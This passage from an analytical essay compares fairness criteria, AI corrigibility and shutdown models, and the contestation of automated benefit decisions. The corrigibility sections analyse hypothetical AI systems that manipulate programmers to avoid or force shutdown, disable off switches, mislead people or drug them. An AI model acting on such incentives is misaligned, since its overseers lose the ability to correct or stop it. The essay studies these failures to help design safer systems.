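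The 95 per cent measures how well the policy serves the average of the respondents' judgements, not how many people would approve of it. The respondents disagreed a good deal. The weight they gave to survival on the waiting list averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20. They were also 26 people from academic communities, who can't speak for patients, donors' families and surgeons.

Even the average depends on how the weights are scaled. Zilberstein and colleagues note that weights need a common scale before anyone can average them. Suppose one person cares only about life years, and another cares equally about life years and fairness. If each person's weights must add up to 1, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the average puts three times as much weight on life years as on fairness. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1 instead, the second person's weights become (0.71,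 0.71), which describe the same preferences, but the ratio in the average falls to about 2.4.

### When criteria conflict

One person deciding alone can face a similar problem, because two things she wants from a rule may be incompatible. A well-known example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. As Green (2022) recounts in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, ProPublica reported in 2016 that the software was biased. Among defendants in one Florida county who were not rearrested within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labelled "high risk". The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that defendants labelled high risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

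Both could be right. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and that 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other will reoffend. In both groups, 80 per cent of the people it flags go on to reoffend (its *precision*), and it flags 80 per cent of those who will reoffend (its *detection rate*).

| | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
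| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who won't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label in the first group as in the second. Better programming can't fix this, because the false-positive rate follows from the other numbers:

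false-positive rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate)

Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, published proofs of such conflicts in 2016 and 2017. The conflicts don't arise if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, but Green calls both cases exceedingly rare. If we write equal precision, equal detection and equal false-positive rates as constraints, normally no model satisfies all three. We can still minimise a weighted sum of the gaps between groups, but then we have to say how much each kind of unfairness matters.

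Green thinks this way of posing the problem is too narrow because it considers only the moment of decision. It leaves out the social conditions that produce different base rates and the harm that follows from a high score, and reformers could work on both. If defendants with high scores got help with getting to court instead of being jailed, a false positive would do much less damage. The formula would still hold, but its consequences would be much less serious. This seems right, though courts would still need a rule for the decisions they have to make before such reforms happen.

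### Who sets the weights

Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that their method gives power to whoever chooses the weights and the limits on harm. They reply that RLHF already does this, because developers set the weights when they choose the annotators. An impact vector at least makes the choice visible, as a published welfare function does, but they describe who should make it as "a governance question that we do not address".

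Voting on which rule to use may not help. If everyone can work out which rule leads to cash, which to services and which to the safety fund, the three groups will rank the rules as they ranked the options, and majority voting will produce the same cycle.

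## Human oversight as an objective

A badly chosen welfare function does less harm if someone can stop the system that is maximising it. Whether an AI system accepts correction is a separate question from who has the power to correct it. Suppose an AI system runs a data centre. If it shuts down whenever its owner says so but ignores a public body like Sanders's proposed commission, it accepts correction only from someone the public didn't choose. The right people could also be in charge but unable to act, for example if the commission had the legal right to stop the system but the system had disabled its off switch. Researchers who write oversight as an objective have mostly worked on getting the system to accept correction.

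### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. Such a system also doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and any systems it builds are corrigible too. They argue that most objectives give a capable agent a reason to behave otherwise. An agent that isn't running can't raise its score, so it does better if nobody turns it off, even if it has no survival instinct.

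The obvious fix is to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for normal operation and c points for obeying the shutdown button, which the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing. The agent can also give up one point of its normal score to manipulate the programmers. Falsely reassuring them cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent, and alarming them raises it to 90 per cent.

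| What the agent does | Expected score | If c = 5 | If c = 10 | If c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the programmers alone | 5 + 0.5c | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Reassures them falsely | 8.1 + 0.1c | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Alarms them | 0.9 + 0.9c | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

If the reward for shutdown, c, is too low, the agent manipulates the programmers into leaving it on, and if it is too high, the agent frightens them into turning it off. The agent does best by leaving them alone only when c is between 7.75 and 10.25. As the agent loses less utility from manipulation, that range shrinks towards exactly 10.

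The right reward for shutting down also changes as the agent's prospects change. Under *utility indifference*, a technique from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, that reward always equals what the agent would expect from carrying on. Soares and colleagues found two faults in their version. The first is that the agent won't make any effort to keep shutdown working. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop on command, because it expects full compensation for a shutdown whether or not they stop.

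The second fault is that the agent can have a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points from watching the coin. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so carrying on is worth 10 points, and the compensation for shutting down is also 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, because it then expects 10 points instead of 5.

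Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties for deception doesn't help much, because the agent still has a reason to look for kinds of manipulation that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They don't find a solution, and suggest that one might require giving up utility maximisation altogether.

### The off-switch game

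*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but isn't sure what that utility is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to an overseer who never makes mistakes, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 8. The robot therefore keeps its off switch, even with no reward for shutting down, because it expects the overseer to use the switch only when that helps.

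If the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 8(1 − e) − 2e = 8 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.2. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, the good and bad outcomes are equally large, and acting beats switching off, deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p, meaning the overseer is wrong less often than the robot. If the bad outcome were −30, acting would be worth only 2, and deferring would be better up to an error rate of about 0.43.

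Deferring helps only if the overseer's choice depends on whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would be worth some fraction of 6, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car can choose the right action and the toddler can't.

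This reason to defer weakens as the robot learns. A robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is good will defer only to an overseer who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Designers could make the robot less sure than its evidence warrants, but it would then sometimes defer when acting is better. Suppose the overseer errs 30 per cent of the time and the robot wrongly believes its action is equally likely to be good or bad. It thinks acting is worth 0 and deferring is worth 2, so it defers. If the action actually has an 80 per cent chance of being good, deferring is worth 5 and acting is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find more generally that overconfident systems are hard to correct and underconfident ones are ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person isn't fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

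Uncertainty also has to be about the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction but doesn't know what satisfies them. It would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist attempts to stop it drugging people. The programmers' mistake was in how they told it to learn what people want, and it isn't uncertain about that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the robot in their game can learn about the goal only from the person's choice. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the off switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

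Adding a second robot makes deference harder to predict. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two robots that can each ask a person for supervision. When the robots don't know whether their interests conflict, one can become more likely to ask as the person becomes less rational.

### Ranking obedience above the task

A designer could make obedience part of the goal instead of relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a system five scores and adds them up with weights that make the safety aims dominate. The example weights in this table meet Nayebi's conditions, assuming that any harmful irreversible step lowers the low-impact score by at least half a point.

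| Aim | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch stays as likely to work as before, down to −1 if not | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if the action leaves other options open, down to −1 if it closes them | 5 |
| The task | −1 to +1 | 1 |

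If the system acts without approval, it loses 20 points on deference. It can't gain any points on switch access, because waiting already gets the maximum score, and it can gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points on the other three aims. It therefore waits, however valuable the task. The weighted sum acts as a lexicographic ordering here because every score has a maximum.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy under such weights always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, takes the least disruptive first step and then does the task as well as it can. The proof doesn't depend on how good the overseer is. In the off-switch example, this policy would still defer to an overseer who errs half the time, even though deferring is worth 3 and acting alone is worth 6.

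If the overseer errs 90 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worth −1. A system that defers is then perfectly corrigible but harmful, while one that ignores her is helpful but incorrigible. Nayebi proves that neither property implies the other, and adds two assumptions to guarantee that the system does no net harm. Under *Vigilance*, the overseer switches the system off whenever she should expect the action to turn out worse than a shutdown, which assumes much of what good oversight is supposed to achieve. Under *Caution*, an immediate shutdown isn't harmful on average.

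In practice, developers would have to train models to estimate the five scores. Nayebi bounds the chance that the system acts alone, lies or does something irreversible by a constant times the error. With the example weights, the constant is 3.2. If the system plans perfectly, the estimated total must be within 0.0025 of the true one in every possible situation, on a scale from −29 to 17, to keep the chance of failure below 3.2 per cent. Larger gaps between the weights would help, but the scores for truthfulness and impact would still have to be accurate in situations the developers never tested.

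Another theorem extends the guarantee to systems that run for many rounds and create other agents, which inherit the same five aims, but it covers only systems that value future points far less than present ones. The theorem assumes that three safety margins are all larger than 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the weights (with the task's weight multiplied by its highest possible score) and γ is how much the system values a point in the next round compared with a point now. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, which is itself less than a quarter of S, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Engineers normally set γ close to 1 for agents that have to plan ahead, so the theorem doesn't cover the long-running systems for which shutdown matters most.

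Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a certain class of environments. Corrigibility can still fit into one number, because the five weighted scores are added into a single number. The environments in the proof let the system rewire its own reward to more than double the best it could otherwise get, and they give positive rewards even in catastrophes, so the reward already doesn't reflect what people want.

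Hackers might also change the system's aims. Nayebi shows that no program can decide, for every altered system, whether it will ever break the rules, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. It is feasible, however, to check whether a system breaks the rules within a limited number of steps.

### Human power as the objective

An off switch gives an overseer one kind of power over events. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes human power in general the quantity to maximise. The system works out, in stages, how many different things each person could achieve if they wanted to, without trying to learn what people do want.

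The first stage is goal attainment, which measures how well person h could achieve a goal g from the current state of the world, s:

C(g, s) = 1 if the goal is already met, and otherwise γ × the average of C(g, s′) over the possible next states s′

If the world ends before the goal is met, C is 0. The factor γ is between 0 and 1, so distant goals count for less. With γ at 0.9, a goal that someone is certain to reach in two steps has a C of 0.81. The system needs a model of how people pursue a given goal, including their mistakes.

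The second stage is individual power, which combines all the goals the person might have:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum of C(g, s)^ζ over all goals g

The unit is the bit. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of eight goals they choose has 3 bits, because 2³ is 8. The parameter ζ (zeta) has to be above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which favours reliable options. At that value, someone choosing between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while someone choosing between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has 0 bits.

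The third stage is aggregate power, which combines everyone's individual power:

P(s) = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξ × I(s)) over all people

The parameter ξ can be any positive number. If ξ is 1, two people with 3 bits each give a sum of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so P is 2. Two people with 1 bit and 5 bits give 1/2 + 1/32, so P is about 0.91. The system therefore prefers the equal distribution, as it does for every positive ξ.

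| | 3 bits and 3 bits | 1 bit and 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Goals within reach, added up | 8 + 8 = 16 | 2 + 32 = 34 |
| Goals within reach, multiplied | 8 × 8 = 64 | 2 × 32 = 64 |
| Aggregate power P, with ξ = 1 | 2 | 0.91 |

P ranks distributions exactly as Atkinson's welfare function does when applied to the number of goals within each person's reach, with ε = 1 + ξ. Heitzig and Potham's objective is therefore always more averse to inequality than the Nash product, which corresponds to ε = 1.

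The preference for equality comes directly from the axiom that moving bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the aggregate, as long as they don't swap places. Another axiom is that discounting everyone's abilities by the same factor never changes the ranking. A third is that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, which keeps the focus on people with little power. Together with some standard conditions, these axioms allow only the formula for P, with ξ still to be chosen. But the axioms for the first stage allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest.

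The choice of ξ determines how strongly the objective protects a person's last bit of power. Suppose everyone has 1 bit, and the system could take one person's bit to empower others. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people can justify this if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 1, the person is protected against a gain to one other, but the aggregate would rise if two others each went from 1 bit to a little over 2 bits. Protecting the person's last bit against gains to a million others takes a ξ of about 20. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), they recommended a ξ of at least 1 to protect a person's last bit. The later axioms also allow smaller values, which don't protect it even against a gain to one other person.

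A final stage combines P over time and over uncertain futures. The system then favours actions that raise long-term power but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, because the measure probably misses something important.

Heitzig and Potham use simple models to work out what such a system would do. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying, because people make mistakes. For example, if people give the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and γ is 0.99, it would ask once. It would make binding promises so that people could plan around it, and it would avoid offering more options than they could handle. They also expect it to follow social norms but don't formally prove this.

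The system's response to being switched off is less reassuring. It would usually let people pause it, unless they were likely to do so often or relied on it heavily. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently take away the power it gives people. Soares and colleagues' second requirement forbids this. Heitzig and Potham also expect the system to mislead people about one another's behaviour in some situations where the truth would leave them able to achieve less. They say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since they happen only when they increase human power by this measure. That is a weak defence, because overseers would want to be able to question whether the measure is right. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to attack the approach, and they have yet to test it with real people.

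### Human override as a cost

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that the more likely people are to override a system, the lower its expected score on almost any goal. Most goals take time to achieve, and people may stop or redirect the system before it finishes. This is true whether the goal is making paperclips or curing diseases, so a harmless goal doesn't make a system safe.

The argument applies to a system that treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect overseers to catch its mistakes. In the off-switch example, this is a robot with p = 1. Acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 − 10e, so deferring is worse if there is any chance that the overseer errs.

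A goal of improving human welfare rules out killing everyone, but it may not rule out manipulating the few people who can switch the system off, for example by controlling what they see. An objective that adds up everyone's welfare would give little weight to harm to so small a group. Clark accepts that this argument fails if the objective counts being governed by accountable people as part of everyone's welfare. It also fails if the objective forbids manipulation outright, though it is disputed whether training can produce a real rule of that kind or only a strong preference that can be outweighed. Even when oversight makes an objective harder to achieve, the system may not resist, because evading oversight may be riskier than accepting it.

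The main reply is that a system should be uncertain about its goals. With p at 0.8 and a reliable overseer, the possibility of an override raises the robot's expected score by 2 points. Clark agrees that the argument doesn't apply to such systems, and says that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are. An agent that is sure of its goal but expects overseers to catch its errors in carrying it out would also value oversight. The reply seems right, but it depends heavily on the system staying uncertain while it learns, and on the overseers being better than the system at spotting its mistakes. Nayebi's design needs neither, because obedience is part of the goal. However, a system built this way also carries out its overseers' mistakes.

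### Who holds the off switch

All these models take the overseer as given and don't address who should appoint her. Suppose an AI system proposes expanding a data centre, which is worth +10 to the owners and −15 to the neighbours. If the overseer represents the owners, the system waits for approval, gets it and builds. If she represents the neighbours, the system waits and she switches it off. The system is equally corrigible in both cases, and both outcomes are optimal in the off-switch game, because the game measures them by the overseer's own utility.

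The models also leave out whether the overseer answers to anyone. Her error rate e is a fixed number, and nothing in the objective lowers it or replaces her if it is too high. A designer could tell the system to obey only a legitimate overseer, but then the system would have to judge who is legitimate. A system with reason to avoid a shutdown would also have reason to judge the overseer illegitimate. Courts and legislatures can remove a bad overseer without relying on the system's judgment, provided that it obeys her replacement.

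Heitzig and Potham's objective has no overseer, and under their axioms one person's power counts as much as another's. The objective therefore gives no special protection to a regulator's ability to stop the system, even though everyone else may depend on it. Someone also has to choose ξ, list the possible goals and, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge, decide who counts as human.

Someone chooses Nayebi's weights too. The proofs show what a system will do if deference has a weight of 10 and the task has a weight of 1, but a developer with access to the code could swap the two numbers. The paper lists connecting the guarantees to audits and other policy requirements as future work.

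## Contestation as an objective

When the overseer of a data centre represents its owners, the neighbours have no off switch. They can argue that a decision was wrong, but this helps only if someone with the power to change the decision has to listen.

A refused benefit claim raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose Rosa applies to an agency for help with her rent. The agency wants to help people who would otherwise fall behind in the coming year, so its software estimates each applicant's chance of falling behind and approves anyone above 50 per cent. It estimates Rosa's chance at 45 per cent, mainly because the agency's records show that she has $9,000 in savings, and refuses her claim.

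### Explanation, recourse, contestation and appeal

| Response | In Rosa's case | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The agency tells her that her savings counted against her | What she knows |
| Recourse | The agency tells her that the software would approve her with savings below $5,000, so she spends some money and reapplies | Her circumstances, and through them a later decision |
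| Contestation | She argues that the money belongs to her sister, or that the agency shouldn't count savings at all | The refusal, or the rule behind it |
| Appeal | She asks an official to review the refusal | The refusal, if the official has the power to reverse it |

An appeal is one procedure through which a person may contest a decision. Rosa could also contest the refusal in court or in a newspaper. And an agency could offer an appeal that gives her no real chance of changing anything, for example by having an official run the same record through the same software.

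Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) define "recourse" more broadly in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, as the systematic process of reversing unfavourable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies, which could include an appeal. They value it because it lets people trust institutions and plan their lives. *The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes the narrower idea that now dominates the technical literature, in which people change their circumstances so that the same model decides differently.

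Recourse in this sense is easy to write as an optimisation problem. The software searches for the smallest change to Rosa's record that would get her approved, leaving out things she can't change, such as her age. Contestation often needs the facts that this search leaves out. "You would have got the job if you were white" is useless as advice but strong evidence for a challenge. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, conclude that a single counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes. They also point out that recourse assumes the original decision was unproblematic. If the money really is her sister's, Rosa shouldn't be advised to spend it.

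### Challenging a decision and challenging a rule

If Rosa is right that the money belongs to her sister, the agency can correct the record and keep its rule. But if she is right that the agency shouldn't count savings at all, it has to change the rule, which may change thousands of other decisions.

Most of the formal work covers only challenges to individual decisions. Huang and Grote put questions about the whole model under "justification", which they treat as the job of developers, auditors and the institutions that use the model, because a layperson can't be expected to test a model's reliability. But they also put the choice of target under justification, and a bad target can seriously harm one person. One of their examples is the health-risk software that predicted cost instead of need, which could fail a sick patient even if her record had no mistakes.

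### Norms and errors

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) noted that formal accounts of contestability were mostly missing from the literature. One exception was Henin and Le Métayer's 2021 framework, in which a person contests a decision by appealing to norms. Their interactive tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against a decision. In Rosa's case, one norm might be that the agency counts all money in the applicant's account, and another that it ignores money she holds for someone else. The system then has to determine which norm takes precedence. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, think the idea is basically sound but hard to put into practice, because someone has to write down all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments.

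Freiesleben and colleagues start from the decision-maker's own aims instead, and compare three decisions:

- The *normatively correct* decision matches the truth. The agency should approve Rosa if she would in fact fall behind on her rent.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve her if p(x) > τ. Here x stands for the true facts about her that the agency has chosen to use, p(x) is the real chance that someone with those facts will fall behind, and τ is the threshold of 50 per cent.
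- The *actual* decision is to approve her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is what the agency's records show and p̂ is the software's estimate.

Rosa can contest the refusal if the actual decision differs from either of the others. She usually can't prove such a difference directly, so Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence.

The simplest ground for contesting the decision is a mistake in the record. If Rosa's own savings are $1,000, and the software gives her 58 per cent once the agency corrects the figure, the agency should reverse its refusal. This argument depends on the software giving the right answer when its inputs are right, which the agency can hardly deny while it relies on the software. To find such mistakes, Rosa would need to see her record and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

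Another kind of evidence is disagreement between equally accurate models. Suppose the agency retrains its software 20 times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting values, and all 20 versions are about equally accurate. If 12 refuse Rosa and 8 approve her, at least 8 of them are wrong about her, so a version picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues think this can justify reversing the decision. It seems a good reason to review her claim but a weak reason to reverse the decision, because most versions still refuse her. The decision would be just as doubtful for someone whom 12 versions approved and 8 refused.

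Rosa could also offer facts that the software doesn't use, such as a letter from her landlord announcing a large rent increase. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the software uses it perfectly, but the proof works only for a threshold of 50 per cent. Suppose the agency sets the threshold at 60 per cent, and 130 of 200 similar applicants would fall behind. Each has a 65 per cent chance of falling behind, so the agency approves them all and makes 70 mistakes. New evidence then splits them into two groups of 100, with chances of 55 and 75 per cent. The agency now refuses the lower group, making 55 mistakes, and approves the higher group, making 25, for a total of 80. The extra evidence still helps by the agency's own standard, because a threshold of 60 per cent makes sense only if a wrongful payment is one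 and a half times as bad as a wrongful refusal. With that weighting, the total falls from 105 to 92.5, though Rosa might weigh the two mistakes differently.

Standard explanations help Rosa less. A *counterfactual explanation* might show her that an almost identical applicant with slightly less money was approved. If similar people should get the same decision, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the other applicant's. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other popular methods. These explanations can show that the software makes a mistake on some case close to Rosa's, but most software does. All of these results are theorems, and they don't show how real claimants would fare against a real agency.

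Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out objections to the agency's aims or its threshold. They reason that most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, so arguments work best when the decision-maker already accepts the principle behind them. That is sensible advice for Rosa if the record is wrong, but it doesn't help her if she thinks the agency shouldn't count savings.

### How much evidence a challenge needs

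Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They require only that the evidence be strong enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. By this standard, the 12–8 split between versions of the software could well be enough for Rosa.

They consider discrimination, data errors and cases in which a generally accurate model is wrong about one person. In their example of the last, a hospital's model labels a vegan as at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often lack iron, but he has thalassaemia, which tends to cause excess iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. To contest the label on these grounds, he needs to know about diet, anaemia and his own condition.

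Discrimination can also be hard to find. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. Even if each protected characteristic has only two values, there are seven combinations to test with three characteristics and 1,023 with ten. An employer or agency that chooses which explanations to give can also pick harmless ones. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker. The limit protects privacy, because with enough questions someone could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. The proposal is conceptual, and they don't say how much cost is tolerable.

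Huang and Grote also differ from Freiesleben and colleagues about the relationship between the two sides. Freiesleben and colleagues assume the agency wants to get decisions right, so a good challenge helps both sides, though they acknowledge that many real cases are adversarial. Huang and Grote assume the institution may prefer to hide its mistakes. This difference matters a great deal if the institution also chooses the objective.

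### Argument graphs

An argument graph links a possible decision to arguments for and against it, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Some systems combine these strengths so that supporting arguments of 0.6 and 0.5 have a joint strength of 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8, and they combine objections in the same way. These systems give the decision a starting score of 0.5. If support is stronger than opposition, the score moves towards 1, covering a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the difference between the two strengths. If opposition is stronger, the score moves towards 0 in the same way.

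Suppose the arguments for paying Rosa are her low income (0.6) and her young child (0.5), and the argument against is her savings (0.9). Combined support is 0.8 and opposition is 0.9, so the score falls by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45, and the system refuses her. Rosa objects that money held for a relative isn't savings, and the agency accepts this as an argument of strength 0.5 against the savings argument. That halves the strength of the savings argument to 0.45, and the score rises to 0.675.

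*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system in which a correction like this carries over to later cases. A language model reads policy documents and writes a general graph of arguments for each possible decision, with a condition for when each argument applies. If Rosa's objection enters the general graph, it also applies to every later claimant who holds money for a relative.

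Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used a language model to write 360 short patient descriptions, and labelled nine treatments for each using rules that an oncologist had helped write and reviewed. They then corrected a version of ArgEval that had middling results, using one patient's case. They adjusted the strengths of some arguments about radiotherapy and clarified two descriptions that the system used to judge whether surgery was suitable. The share of recommendations that matched the labels rose from 80 to 88 per cent across all the patients.

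This result is promising, although the underlying language model had already matched about 88 per cent without a graph. The model's reasoning was, however, much harder to inspect and correct. Dejl and colleagues made the corrections themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether patients or doctors could do so. They also had an answer key, so they could check that the correction was an improvement. If Rosa persuades the agency to ignore savings altogether, there will be no answer key to check whether the agency was right to agree.

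Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, turn contestation into something very close to an optimisation problem. Their method takes an argument graph and a desired score for the decision, then adjusts the weights on the links between arguments until the decision reaches that score. It uses gradients to identify which weights matter most, much as in training a neural network. It worked well on artificial graphs that resembled recommender systems and neural networks.

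Taking the desired score as given is reasonable for film recommendations, because a user who wants a different recommendation knows her own taste. In Rosa's original graph, cutting the weight on the savings argument from 1 to just under 0.89 would get her approved. But the method would do the same for an applicant who had lied about her savings. It works out how to change the rule so that a challenge succeeds, and someone else has to decide whether the challenge is justified.

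### Counting reversals

An agency that wants to handle challenges well might try to minimise the number of refusals it has to reverse. Few reversals could mean either that its decisions are good or that appealing is hard. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 people a year, 40 of them appeal, and all 40 succeed. It could reduce reversals by making better decisions, or by lengthening the appeal form and shortening the deadline.

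| | Now | Half as many errors | Harder appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Share who appeal | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Reversals | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Wrongful refusals that stand | 60 | 30 | 90 |

An agency that minimises reversals will make appealing harder, which leaves three times as many people wrongly refused as halving its errors would. Maximising reversals would reward an agency for doubling its errors, since that would produce 80 reversals a year. The share of appeals that succeed doesn't distinguish between the options, because it is 100 per cent in every column.

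The better objective is to minimise the number of wrongful refusals that stand, and this does favour halving the errors. But the agency can't get that number from its own records, because it hears least from people who never appeal. It could estimate the number by having independent officials carefully re-examine a random sample of refusals. For example, if 20 refusals in a sample of 200 turned out to be wrong, about a tenth of all its refusals are probably wrong.

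Even this objective treats appeals only as a way of fixing errors. An agency with perfect records and no appeals would score zero, the best possible result. The officials would also have to judge the sample by the agency's rules. If those rules count savings, refusing Rosa because of her own savings isn't an error, however strongly she objects.

### The right to contest in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats contestation as a right that people have whether or not it improves the agency's results. Under Article 22(3), people subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing have at least the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and "to contest the decision". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in a case about credit scores.

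The regulation contains very little detail on what contesting a decision involves. Freiesleben and colleagues note that researchers have mostly read Article 22 as supporting a right to an explanation, which should then help people contest decisions, and they point to the Court's February 2025 judgment in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet (C-203/22). They argue that the article can support more than this. The right to express a point of view fits with letting people submit new evidence, and an explanation could include access to the model to try other inputs. They say only that people "arguably" have these rights. The EU's AI Act also contains a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems. As with Rosa's savings, a person may learn from an explanation what to challenge but still have no one to take the challenge to.

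A planner could make the right to contest a constraint, so that every automated refusal must come with a way to challenge it. But an agency might formally satisfy this constraint with a long form and a short deadline. To prevent this, the constraint would have to specify how easy the form must be to complete, who reviews the challenge and what the reviewer can change.

### Keeping the disagreement open

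Even an excellent appeal system ends in a decision, but some critics of optimisation think disagreements about values should stay open.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone can't settle what counts as a safe system when the people it affects disagree. They distinguish *normative uncertainty*, in which there is something to learn about what people want, from *normative indeterminacy*, in which no prior standard or consensus exists. A system can reduce its uncertainty by observing people, but more observation won't resolve indeterminacy, because people still have to work out a standard together.

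Dobbe and colleagues therefore treat dissent as feedback "outside the distribution of previous inputs", drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who sees dissent as how a democracy learns that a law needs to change. An agency could train a model on past appeals to predict which ones will succeed. But if Rosa is the first person to argue that compensation for an injury shouldn't count as savings, the model can't learn from past appeals how much weight that argument deserves. The agency can add the argument to the objective afterwards, as Dejl and colleagues' system would allow, but people have to judge it first.

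Agonistic democrats go further. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe holds that conflict between adversaries is a permanent part of politics, and that a free society needs an arena for it and shouldn't try to end it in consensus. In *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, Crawford (2016) applies this to ranking algorithms, which produce clear winners and hide most of the process of choosing them. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, users of the website Reddit tried to identify the bombers from photographs. Hundreds voted up the theory that a missing student was one of the bombers. It became the leading theory, and the ranking made it look like the agreed view, although many people in the discussion bitterly disagreed. The student had nothing to do with the attack.

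Someone still has to decide. Rosa's rent is due this month, and an agency that leaves her claim open until everyone agrees about savings has in effect refused it. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge this dilemma between including enough people and reaching a resolution. They suggest that developers settle in advance any issues that would stop the system from working, and leave other questions to the people affected. If no consensus emerges, they want developers to keep the option of not building the system. That option is easier to defend for facial recognition than for rent support, because claimants need some way of getting paid.

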